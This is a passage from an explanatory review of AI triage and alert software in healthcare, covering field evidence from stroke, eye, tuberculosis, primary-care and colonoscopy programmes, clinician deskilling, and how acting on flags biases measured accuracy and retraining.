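Non-randomised studies have found similar savings. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes one study which reported that, once the software was in use, patients at a specialist centre started the procedure 15 minutes sooner and transfers from smaller hospitals took 37 minutes less. Some of that gain may have come from hospitals' other efforts to shorten these times.

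The Houston trial gave less clear evidence on whether patients recovered better. After 90 days, 42% of those treated with the alerts in place could live independently, compared with 32% before, but the adjusted odds ratio of 1.3 had a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0. The trial was too small to detect the modest benefit that saving 11 minutes might bring. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than saving 11 minutes could plausibly explain. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues could not account for the drop, though they note that slightly fewer patients in the later group had a blockage in the internal carotid artery, which carries a higher risk of death.

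## AI screening in clinics with few specialists

In Houston, a stroke alert went straight to a team that could remove the clot. Many of the clinics with the most to gain from screening software have no such team, so a nurse or a clinician with a few years of training sees the alert. The nearest specialist may be hours away, and the tests needed to confirm or rule out the disease may be in short supply.

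### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. According to Fudzilla, Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country has about 4.5 million of them and only 200 retinal specialists.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying out Google's software for reading photographs of the retina. Previously, a nurse had photographed each eye, made a first assessment and sent the images to an ophthalmologist, whose answer could take weeks. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in how well they could read the images. The software was meant to give an answer while the patient was still at the clinic.

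Conditions at the clinics often made screening harder. Few clinics had a room that nurses could darken, and bright light shrinks the pupils, which makes the photographs worse. The software rejected about a fifth of the images as ungradable. The rules required a referral for these patients, so some faced a trip to a specialist because of the lighting in the room. Nurses spent time retaking photographs and were frustrated when the software rejected an image they felt able to read themselves. The images also had to be uploaded to a remote server, so a slow connection delayed everyone in the queue.

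Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a positive result would mean travelling to a hospital that was hard to reach. They doubted that the result would be worth the trouble it caused, but they did not necessarily distrust the software.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) later tested the same approach on a larger scale, with 7,651 patients screened in Thailand's national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease, so it can work well in ordinary clinics. But because a regional retina specialist also checked every image as a safety measure, the study doesn't show how nurses would respond without that check.

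It also shows how much follow-up such a programme needs. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, some because of poor eyesight or an ungradable image. If Thailand met its 60% target, the same rate would produce about 850,000 referrals a year, or more than 4,000 for each retinal specialist. General ophthalmologists could see many of these patients, and some would already have a specialist, but reading images faster would not by itself provide the appointments.

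### Tuberculosis software and the supply of tests

Tuberculosis programmes use software to score chest X-rays and decide who should give a sputum sample. A laboratory then tests the sample, often with Xpert, a machine that detects the bacterium's DNA.

Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended this kind of software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation, which remains in its current guidelines (WHO, 2025), is conditional, meaning that it may not suit every setting. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that six products have met WHO's standards, and that people who screen positive still need a confirmatory test before treatment.

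WHO advises programmes to calibrate the software's score threshold locally, rather than setting a universal one, and then to keep comparing the software's results with human readings and laboratory tests. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* that programmes should decide what share of cases they want to catch, then find the threshold that achieves it. Programmes should check the threshold again after a major software update, because the same score may no longer mean the same thing.

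A programme in Tondo, a crowded and poor district of Manila, instead started by setting its software to flag about the same share of people as its radiologists had. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, screened people there with an X-ray machine on a truck. Before the software arrived, radiologists working on site had referred 35% of people for a test. Matching that share was meant to disrupt the work less and make staff more willing to accept the software. The laboratory's capacity set a similar upper limit, because the team could screen up to 87 people a day but the laboratory could accept only 30 referrals based on the software's score, or about 35%.

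To find the threshold at which the software would flag as many X-rays as the radiologists had referred, the team ran it on 641 earlier X-rays. The radiologists had referred 224 of these, and the 224th highest score was 27. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to avoid missing cases. Within two weeks the software was flagging 37.5% of people, more than the laboratory could handle, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Almost eight months later, the team raised it again to 32.

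This table shows how different thresholds would have affected people with scores of at least 28. The last column, calculated from the published counts, compares each row with the one above it:

| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Tests saved per extra case missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 57 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 30 |
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 10 |

The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340 cases (26%). Some of those people might still have been tested, because the programme also took samples from anyone with symptoms. But the table leaves out cases with scores below 28, most of whom were tested only if they had symptoms.

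By the time the team raised the threshold again, the software was flagging only 32.6% of people, so the laboratory's limit did not require the change. But the higher threshold freed up tests as screening expanded. Based on the published dates and counts, monthly screening rose from about 1,070 people to about 1,500, while monthly referrals based on the score rose only from about 350 to 370. Cases found through those referrals rose from about 52 a month to 64. The higher threshold may therefore have helped the team find more cases overall, despite missing a few people with scores just below it, but screening might have expanded anyway.

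The programme also increased its capacity by buying two more Xpert machines and hiring technicians. Speed mattered because many people in Tondo move often, for example to follow work at the port. If the laboratory had accepted more samples than it could process quickly, some patients would have moved away before their results arrived.

Manufacturers' thresholds can be too high for other programmes. In a Ugandan screening programme, only 5.4% of people scored at or above the recommended 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, another 11.6% scored between 0.1 and 0.49 and still had a risk above 1%. Testing them too would roughly triple the number of tests, which may be worthwhile only if the laboratory can process them.

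### Overruling the tuberculosis score

WHO allows tuberculosis programmes to use software instead of human readers to interpret X-rays, but many have been reluctant to do so. *Early user experience and lessons learned using ultra-portable digital X-ray* describes interviews with early users of portable X-ray machines and tuberculosis software. Most sites still had a radiologist or other clinician interpret the X-rays, and only one site trusted the software to replace radiologists.

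Staff in Manila knew that the software could perform as well as human readers, but disagreeing with it on individual X-rays still lowered their confidence in it. One said it marked some X-rays negative when "we can clearly see that there is something there". A radiologist could override the software and refer the patient anyway. Another staff member wanted to be able to test more people below the threshold, then reconsidered, saying "it uses resources, so maybe not". The scarcity of tests may therefore keep staff from overriding some results they think are wrong.

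Radiologists in Chinese township health centres saw the software's result after making their own reading and could then change their minds. *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding* reports 235 disagreements:

| Radiologist's first reading | Software's result | Disagreements | Radiologist accepted the software's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No active tuberculosis | Active tuberculosis | 226 | 30 (13%) |
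| Active tuberculosis | No active tuberculosis | 9 | 5 (56%) |

The radiologists were more willing to drop a suspicion than to add one, although nine cases are too few to show how large the difference is. Adding a suspicion also creates more work. Overall, the software was more sensitive than the radiologists and about as specific, so some of the 196 flags they rejected may have been correct.

Evidence from Vietnam suggests that rejecting most such flags may still have been reasonable. In *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis*, software and physicians both read about 25,000 X-rays at district health facilities. The software classified 13% to 16% of them as suggestive of tuberculosis, depending on the quarter, and the physicians 8% to 11%. When both classified an X-ray as suggestive, 387 of 1,337 valid Xpert tests (29%) were positive,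 compared with 10 of the 724 other valid tests (1.4%).

That second group includes patients whom only the software flagged, patients whom only the physician suspected, and patients whom neither did. It also leaves out many of the disputed cases. The software alone must have flagged at least 1,369 X-rays, but no more than 724 of those patients had a valid test. If the untested patients were similar to the tested ones, patients whom only the software flagged rarely had tuberculosis. A programme with plenty of tests might still want to test them.

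### Red warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. These officers treat conditions ranging from fevers to high blood pressure, often without a senior colleague to consult.

Penda's assistant, AI Consult, checks clinicians' notes with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the model reviews everything written so far. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks moderate concerns, which the clinician can read or ignore. A red warning opens a pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

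Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the warnings right. It first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward about changing it. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda had to coach them to write during the visit, so that any warning about a prescription would come before the patient received the medicine.

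In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied almost 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians access to AI Consult. For the rest, the software ran silently, so the researchers knew which warnings it would have shown. They counted the visits "left in red", meaning that the software's last response on at least one part of the visit was red.

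At first, clinicians in both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. Showing them the warnings made almost no difference. Penda's reviewers thought that most red warnings were sound, so after a month the company began to promote the tool actively. Colleagues who used it well coached others every week. Managers told clinicians how often they left visits in red and how they compared with their peers, and praised those who did well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

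Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of visits. This table shows how much less common errors were among clinicians with AI Consult, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Type of error | First month | With active support |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests ordered | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
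| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The coaching probably helped, but the study can't isolate its effect. During the first month, clinicians were still getting used to the software, and Penda made it faster and adjusted which problems triggered a warning. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap.

The published figures imply that physicians reviewing only the visit notes found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with AI Consult and 57% without it. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error. AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

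When the software's last response on treatment was green, the physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% when it was red. A clinician who stopped thinking about the plan after seeing a green tick would miss many errors.

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tool improved patients' health. The study randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

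After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment makes sense because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups, with one supplying 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. Neither the raw nor the adjusted figures establish a benefit, and failure was so rare that the trial could have detected only a large one.

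An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases, which suggests that clinicians relied on the advice much less than they should have. A newer model would probably give better advice, but that would not help much if clinicians treated it the same way.

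Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians in this trial had no added incentives to use AI Consult, so the trial doesn't show what the tool could achieve with active support. The trial also started only four days after the earlier study ended. Some clinicians in the control group may therefore have recently used the tool and learned from it, which would make the two groups more alike.

Clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes, and experts more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, a saving larger than the 4 cents the model cost to run. These gains are useful for a clinic with little money, but they are not evidence that patients recovered better.

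### Oral cancer screening in Taiwan

In eastern Taiwan, where oral cancer specialists are scarce, trained non-specialist staff photographed the mouths of 602 people with handheld devices. Software then rated each lesion green (no action), yellow (follow-up) or red (referral to a specialist). *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the software's ratings with those of three specialists.

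The software checked the quality of each photograph immediately and allowed staff up to three attempts. Even so, 533 of 4,816 images (11%) were unusable, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. A screening programme would have to decide what to do when it had no usable image of part of a patient's mouth. If it referred everyone with an unusable image, it could cause unnecessary journeys, as happened in Thailand.

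The three specialists first reviewed the remaining images independently. They disagreed with one another about 112 lesions and resolved these differences at a meeting. Their disagreements show that some lesions are hard even for experts to classify. The counts before and after the meeting suggest that 46 of the software's 68 red flags were on disputed lesions, although the paper's totals don't fully add up.

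After the meeting, the specialists confirmed 12 of the 68 red flags as high-risk lesions. They also found four high-risk lesions that the software had not rated red. It had missed two entirely and rated one yellow and one green. One of the four was near the edge of the photograph. Sensitivity was 75%, but with only 16 high-risk lesions, the confidence interval ran from 51% to 90%.

These figures may overstate the software's performance because the specialists could see its ratings, which may have influenced their own. They did not have biopsies for every lesion, so "high-risk" here means that a specialist would refer the patient, not that the patient had cancer.

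The specialists found the four missed lesions because they looked at every image, but a programme that did this routinely would save them little time. If specialists reviewed only the red flags, they would check 68 lesions instead of more than 4,000 images, but probably nobody would notice the two lesions the software didn't detect. Reviewing the yellow flags too would have caught one of the four. The study didn't measure how the staff who took the photographs would have acted on the ratings alone.

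### Scarce specialists or scarce follow-up

There is only thin evidence that clinicians rely more on software when they have no specialist to ask. Penda's clinical officers often worked without senior support, yet at first they left red warnings unresolved in nearly as many visits as colleagues who never saw the warnings. *Understanding Providers' Attitude Toward AI in India's Informal Health Care Sector* found that most of the providers surveyed believed in AI, but fewer intended to use it to diagnose tuberculosis. Their intentions depended partly on their confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in local radiologists.

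There is better evidence that scarce follow-up discourages action. It can do so even when staff believe the flag. Referring a patient is worthwhile if:

chance of disease × chance of getting treatment after the journey × benefit of treatment > burden of the journey

Suppose treatment does 20 times as much good as the journey to hospital does harm. If the hospital treats every patient who arrives with the disease, a 5% chance of disease justifies a referral. If it can treat only half of them, the chance must be at least 10%. Doubling the harm of the journey has the same effect. A nurse who refers fewer flagged patients to a distant, overcrowded hospital may therefore be using the software's output sensibly.

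In Manila, where staff collected sputum on the spot, about 98% of the people flagged by the software had an Xpert test. No distant hospital had to agree to see them, and the team had set the threshold so that the laboratory could keep up. But testing flagged people was also the programme's standard procedure, so staff had less discretion than the clinicians in Kenya.

Clinicians don't always act on AI warnings, though, even when follow-up care is nearby. Penda's clinics had laboratories and pharmacies on site, so clinicians could have acted on many of the red warnings during the same visit, but they often didn't until the coaching began. Some problems still needed a specialist. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes Njeri, a Penda clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant. She referred the child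 to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started treatment.

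## How repeated use changes clinicians and the performance figures

Penda's clinicians began to resolve more of AI Consult's red warnings only after the first month, so a study that ended then would have missed the change. Longer use may also affect how well clinicians work without the software. Once staff act on its flags, a hospital's records no longer show what would have happened without them, so the software is harder to judge or retrain.

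### Four Polish centres before and after AI

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the live image. Like clinicians who use AI triage, endoscopists work with flags all day, many of them false, although this isn't triage in the strict sense. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

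In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date. The 19 endoscopists in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
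| Three months before the launch | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma without the software were 31% lower after the launch than before it (confidence interval 11% to 47% lower).

Other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the later figure excludes the first 100 at each centre after the launch. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. Patients from the waiting list may also have had fewer adenomas. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown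 for more than a third of patients, which limits how well the analysis can adjust for differences between patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation could have contributed.

The detection rate with the software on, 25.3%, doesn't show whether the endoscopists lost skill. In an earlier randomised trial, the same product raised detection by about a fifth. If it helped that much in Poland, the rate without it would have been about 21%, close to the actual 22.4%. A change in patients or workload that affected every colonoscopy would therefore explain all three figures, but so would a decline in the endoscopists' own performance that the software only partly made up for.

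The drop was largest at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand. This could be regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change. In a reply to letters about the study, the researchers call it hypothesis-generating.

If the decline is real, it also casts doubt on some randomised trials. As Budzyń and colleagues point out, a trial can exaggerate the benefit of AI if using it has made the same doctors worse without it. Comparing only the days with and without the software would suggest that it raised detection by 2.9 percentage points, but detection before the launch was higher than on either.

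### Results from Norway, Japan and the United States

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. The endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

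| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely, although the two studies measured different things. The Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 mm, and a decline could have been concentrated among those. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may have paid it little attention, which would have given them less opportunity to become dependent on it.

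A Japanese hospital put computer-aided detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in detection rates in the rooms without the software among 4,712 matched patients. In those rooms, endoscopists who started with high detection rates kept improving, while those who started with low rates stayed about the same. However, doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the software.

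Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that endoscopists in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers without the software and only 16 with it. They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group answers that the software mainly helps with small, subtle growths, so it was unlikely to affect the detection of these cancers, which averaged 21 mm across. They think the patients in the two groups probably differed. The dispute also covers high-grade adenomas, which the reply reports as 4.6% without the software and 3.0% with it, although the counts were 79 and 72 in groups of equal size. The percentages seem to be shares of all growths found, which would fall if the software merely added small growths to the total. The difference in cancers is harder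 to dismiss, but it rests on few cases.

The largest study took place in the US veterans' health system, where Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues randomised facilities to receive the software or not (*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, 2026). *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the detection rate rose from 50.7% before the launch to 54.9% after it at the 42 facilities with the software, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it. At the Polish centres, by contrast, detection fell even with the software on, which makes it more likely that something besides AI lowered detection there. The published US comparison covers facilities with the software available, so it doesn't show how their doctors would do if it broke down.

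### Learning from the flags

Clinicians can also learn from AI flags. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies each performed after training, all without AI, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also seemed to spend about a minute longer looking, although 38% of the times were missing. They may have learned to slow down because of frequent alerts during training. With only three people in each group, one or two naturally careful trainees could account for the whole difference.

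Results from the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists offer weaker support. Their rate stayed above its starting point after the AI was removed, but their later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Adjusting for these differences almost eliminated the increase. Three of the seven endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting gain.

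People may learn less when AI does the whole task. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%. AI that marks a spot on a live endoscopy image leaves more for the learner to do, because the endoscopist still has to decide whether the spot is an adenoma, and the laboratory result later shows whether that decision was right. Clinicians rarely get such clear feedback on a sepsis alert, and the nurse who passes it on may never learn the patient's diagnosis.

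An editorial on the veterans' study warns that AI could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the trainee works without it. Supervisors who see only the trainee's AI-assisted results would have no way of noticing those weaknesses.

### Skill, vigilance and trust

A doctor who has lost skill can no longer recognise some adenomas, even when trying hard. One who has lost vigilance can still recognise them but looks less carefully. Learned trust is a change in how people respond to flags as they discover when the software tends to be right. It can improve their decisions. The three would show up differently in tests:

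| | Loss of skill | Loss of vigilance | Learned trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test on recorded cases, no AI | Worse | About the same | About the same |
| Routine work without AI | Worse | Worse | About the same |
| After AI is removed for good | Slow recovery, with practice | Probably quick recovery | Little effect |
| Response to flags | May accept more wrong ones | Accepts more of all kinds | Accepts right ones more than wrong ones |

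The Polish endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so a loss of vigilance seems more likely than a loss of skill within three months. Lenharo describes a clearer case of lost skill, in which accountants had forgotten several routine tasks after more than a decade with an automated system. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the Polish endoscopists had become less motivated and focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less with the software on, but that doesn't show how they search when it is off. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may disappear once AI is permanently removed, which would reconcile the two studies.

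In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more benign explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists who expect the software to spot polyps may focus on exposing more of the bowel wall. That could be a good use of their time while the software is on, and would become a problem only when the software fails or misleads them.

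Changes in trust are easier to see in how people use the software. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert, while those in mid-career had learned to ignore false ones and used the software as a backup. Most of the oldest group had stopped using it because the alerts distracted them, although several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved. The interviews can't show whether their judgement of the software was correct. The same doubt applies to the radiologists who came to reject fewer flags for blood clots, and to the doctors who gradually stopped opening SHAKED.

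A hospital could test whether staff learn to tell right flags from wrong ones by showing them the same set in the first month and again a year later. If they accept more of the right flags and no more of the wrong ones, they have learned to tell them apart better, but if they accept more of both, they may be checking less. Researchers could separate skill from vigilance by randomising endoscopists, rather than days, to work with or without AI for several months, recording how long each doctor looks and testing everyone on the same videos before, during and after. Nobody seems to have run such a trial yet.

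Whether clinicians lose skill or vigilance matters because the remedies differ. Practice without AI should help preserve skill, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling it, either in routine work or on a simulator. They also advise hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Simulator practice doesn't deprive any patient of the software's help, but doctors who know they are being tested may be unusually vigilant, so a loss of vigilance would show only in routine work.

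### When a prevented event counts as a false alarm

Even if clinicians don't change, successfully treating flagged patients can make the software look less accurate. Suppose it flags 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would deteriorate without treatment, giving a PPV of 20%. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 80 of the deteriorations. The records then show 120 patients who deteriorated and 880 who did not. The measured PPV is now 12% because the 80 patients the system helped are counted as false alarms.

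Measured sensitivity also falls. If another 100 patients deteriorate without a flag, the software has identified 200 of the 300 patients at risk, or 67%, but the sensitivity calculated from the records is 120 of 220, or 55%.

If staff are equally likely to act on true and false flags, then:

measured PPV = PPV without treatment × (1 − response rate × share of events that treatment prevents)

Three hospitals with identical patients and software, and a treatment that prevents half of deteriorations, would get these results:

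| Response rate | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 20% |
| 20% | 180 | 18% |
| 80% | 120 | 12% |

Ranking these hospitals by PPV would put the one that ignores every flag at the top. Similarly, a successful training campaign within one hospital could make the algorithm appear less accurate.

The four health systems that used Epic's second sepsis model had live alerts, so differences in how clinicians responded could explain part of the gap in their results, though probably only a small part. In the SCREEN trial, visible alerts changed treatment only modestly, and a patient who gets antibiotics early usually still counts as a sepsis case. Clinicians' responses should affect the performance figures more for outcomes that a prompt response can prevent, such as cardiac arrest. They barely affect the figures for detecting cancer on a mammogram, because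 the tumour is still there when a woman is recalled.

*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) makes a broader objection to judging alerts by sensitivity and PPV. Even in data that no alert has influenced, the number of true flags is only an upper limit on how many events staff could prevent by acting on them. In the example, the limit is 200 and staff prevented 80. Another algorithm with the same PPV might flag only patients whom treatment can't help, so acting on its flags would prevent no events. The relevant measure is the difference between outcomes with the alert and without it, which can't be calculated from a table of flags and events.

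### Flags that confirm themselves

Clinicians' response can also make a poor algorithm look good. Suppose a hospital defines deterioration as a transfer to intensive care, and 100 of 1,000 flagged patients would need one. Worried by the flags, staff also transfer 60 others who would have recovered on the ward. Measured PPV rises from 10% to 16%, even though the extra transfers don't help those patients and take up 60 intensive care beds.

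Sepsis alerts carry a similar risk because researchers often infer infection from orders for antibiotics and blood cultures. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, researchers may count it as a correct prediction of sepsis.

Sometimes the flag determines whether clinicians test a patient for the disease. In the Manila tuberculosis programme, most people with scores below the threshold had a sputum test only if they had symptoms. Cases among those not tested went uncounted, which would make the software's sensitivity look too high.

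Both distortions can occur at once. If flags prevent 80 transfers and prompt 80 unnecessary ones, the measured PPV stays the same, so a hospital can't conclude from a steady monthly figure that the flags have no effect.

### Retraining on altered records

Hospitals retrain algorithms to keep up with changes in their patients, but the new data include the effects of the old flags. For example, a group of patients might have a 20% risk of deterioration at a hospital that flags anyone above 15%. Staff respond to the flags by treating these patients early, which lowers the recorded rate to 12%. A model retrained on these records puts their risk at 12% and stops flagging them. If staff then stop treating them early, the rate returns to 20%, and more patients deteriorate until the next retraining restores the flags.

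Self-confirming flags have the opposite effect. Patients the software flags get more tests and more diagnoses, so the retrained model rates similar patients as even riskier. Patients the software rarely flags get fewer tests, so they look healthier than they are.

Unequal testing can also affect who gets flagged when a hospital adds new data to a model. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined the effect of adding laboratory results that only some patients have. In one experiment, which flagged patients with the top 20% of scores, the update reduced flags for admitted patients without lab results. The share of them flagged fell by 72% to 80% in every racial group, and from 6.3% to 0.7% among those covered by Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes. Keeping the original model and adding a separate term for lab results preserved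 the order of patients without results, but patients with results still moved ahead in the ranking. Changing the list of alerts directly worked better than any change to the model. If flags also help determine who gets blood tests, as they do with some sepsis alerts, each update could widen the gap between patients with and without results.

### Withholding some flags at random

One remedy is to hide a random share of the flags and see what happens to those patients. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated this for software that predicts whether a laboratory test will be abnormal. When the software predicts a result with high confidence, an alert suggests not ordering the test. If doctors comply, the prediction can't be checked, and the tests still performed are the ones whose results were hardest to predict.

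If a hospital withholds 10% of alerts at random, doctors order the tests as usual in those cases, and each result counts ten times (1 divided by 0.1) to stand in for the alerts that doctors saw. Cases that would not have triggered an alert count once. In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged patients, the hospital would withhold 100 flags. About 20 of those patients would deteriorate, which gives the correct PPV of 20%.

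But only 12 of the 100 would have deteriorated if staff had seen the flags, so withholding them leads to eight deteriorations that treatment could have prevented. The measurement is also imprecise, since 20 events in 100 patients are compatible with a PPV from about 13% to 29%. Withholding 400 flags would narrow the range to about 16% to 24%, but would lead to 32 preventable deteriorations.

Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the hospital already knows that the alert helps. If nobody knows, withholding it from some patients is no worse than not having bought it, and may spare them unnecessary treatment. The SCREEN researchers could reasonably take this position when they kept alerts silent on each ward until its turn to receive them. Once good evidence shows that the alert prevents harm, the eight patients have a strong complaint, especially if nobody told them.

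A hospital can reduce the risk to patients by withholding more flags near the threshold and very few at the highest scores. The weights still correct for the uneven rates, but a patient whose flag was withheld at a 2% chance counts as 50 patients, so one unusual case can distort the result. Withholding flags only near the threshold would avoid endangering the sickest patients, but would give no information about them.

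Withholding flags also doesn't recreate the hospital as it was before the software. If nurses have come to treat the absence of a flag as reassurance, a patient whose flag is hidden may get less attention than they would have years earlier. The flags would then seem more valuable than they are, as AI may have seemed in comparison with the Polish "off" days. Telling staff that the system hides some flags might keep them alert, but it could also lead them to recheck many patients who are fine.

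### Silent periods and estimates of treatment

In a silent period, the software calculates scores but shows them to nobody. Before launch, this delays any benefit but doesn't take away a benefit patients already have. Several of the Boston hospitals tested Epic's model this way, so alerts could not have influenced their results. Those results go out of date as patients and treatments change. A later silent period would update them. But at a hospital with 1,000 flags a month like those in the example, a silent month would mean 80 extra deteriorations, compared with eight if the hospital hid a tenth of the flags. Results from that month might also differ because of the season.

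The hospital could instead leave every flag on and estimate statistically what would have happened without treatment. This requires comparable patients who went untreated, but staff usually have reasons for not treating someone. Suppose staff leave 200 of the 1,000 flagged patients untreated because those patients look well, and 20 of them deteriorate. Of the other 800, 180 would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents half of those events. The measured PPV is 11% (110 of 1,000). An analyst who assumed the untreated patients were typical would estimate 10%, which is further from the true 20%. Better records of how patients looked would help, but if staff treat nearly everyone at high risk, there is almost nobody to compare them with. A wrong estimate can also harm patients if the hospital uses it to stop flagging people who need help.

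If a hospital publishes its response rate alongside its PPV, readers can estimate the PPV without treatment by applying the formula above with a treatment effect from a randomised trial. With a measured PPV of 12% and a response rate of 80%, the PPV without treatment would be 20% if treatment prevents half of the events, and 15% if it prevents a quarter.
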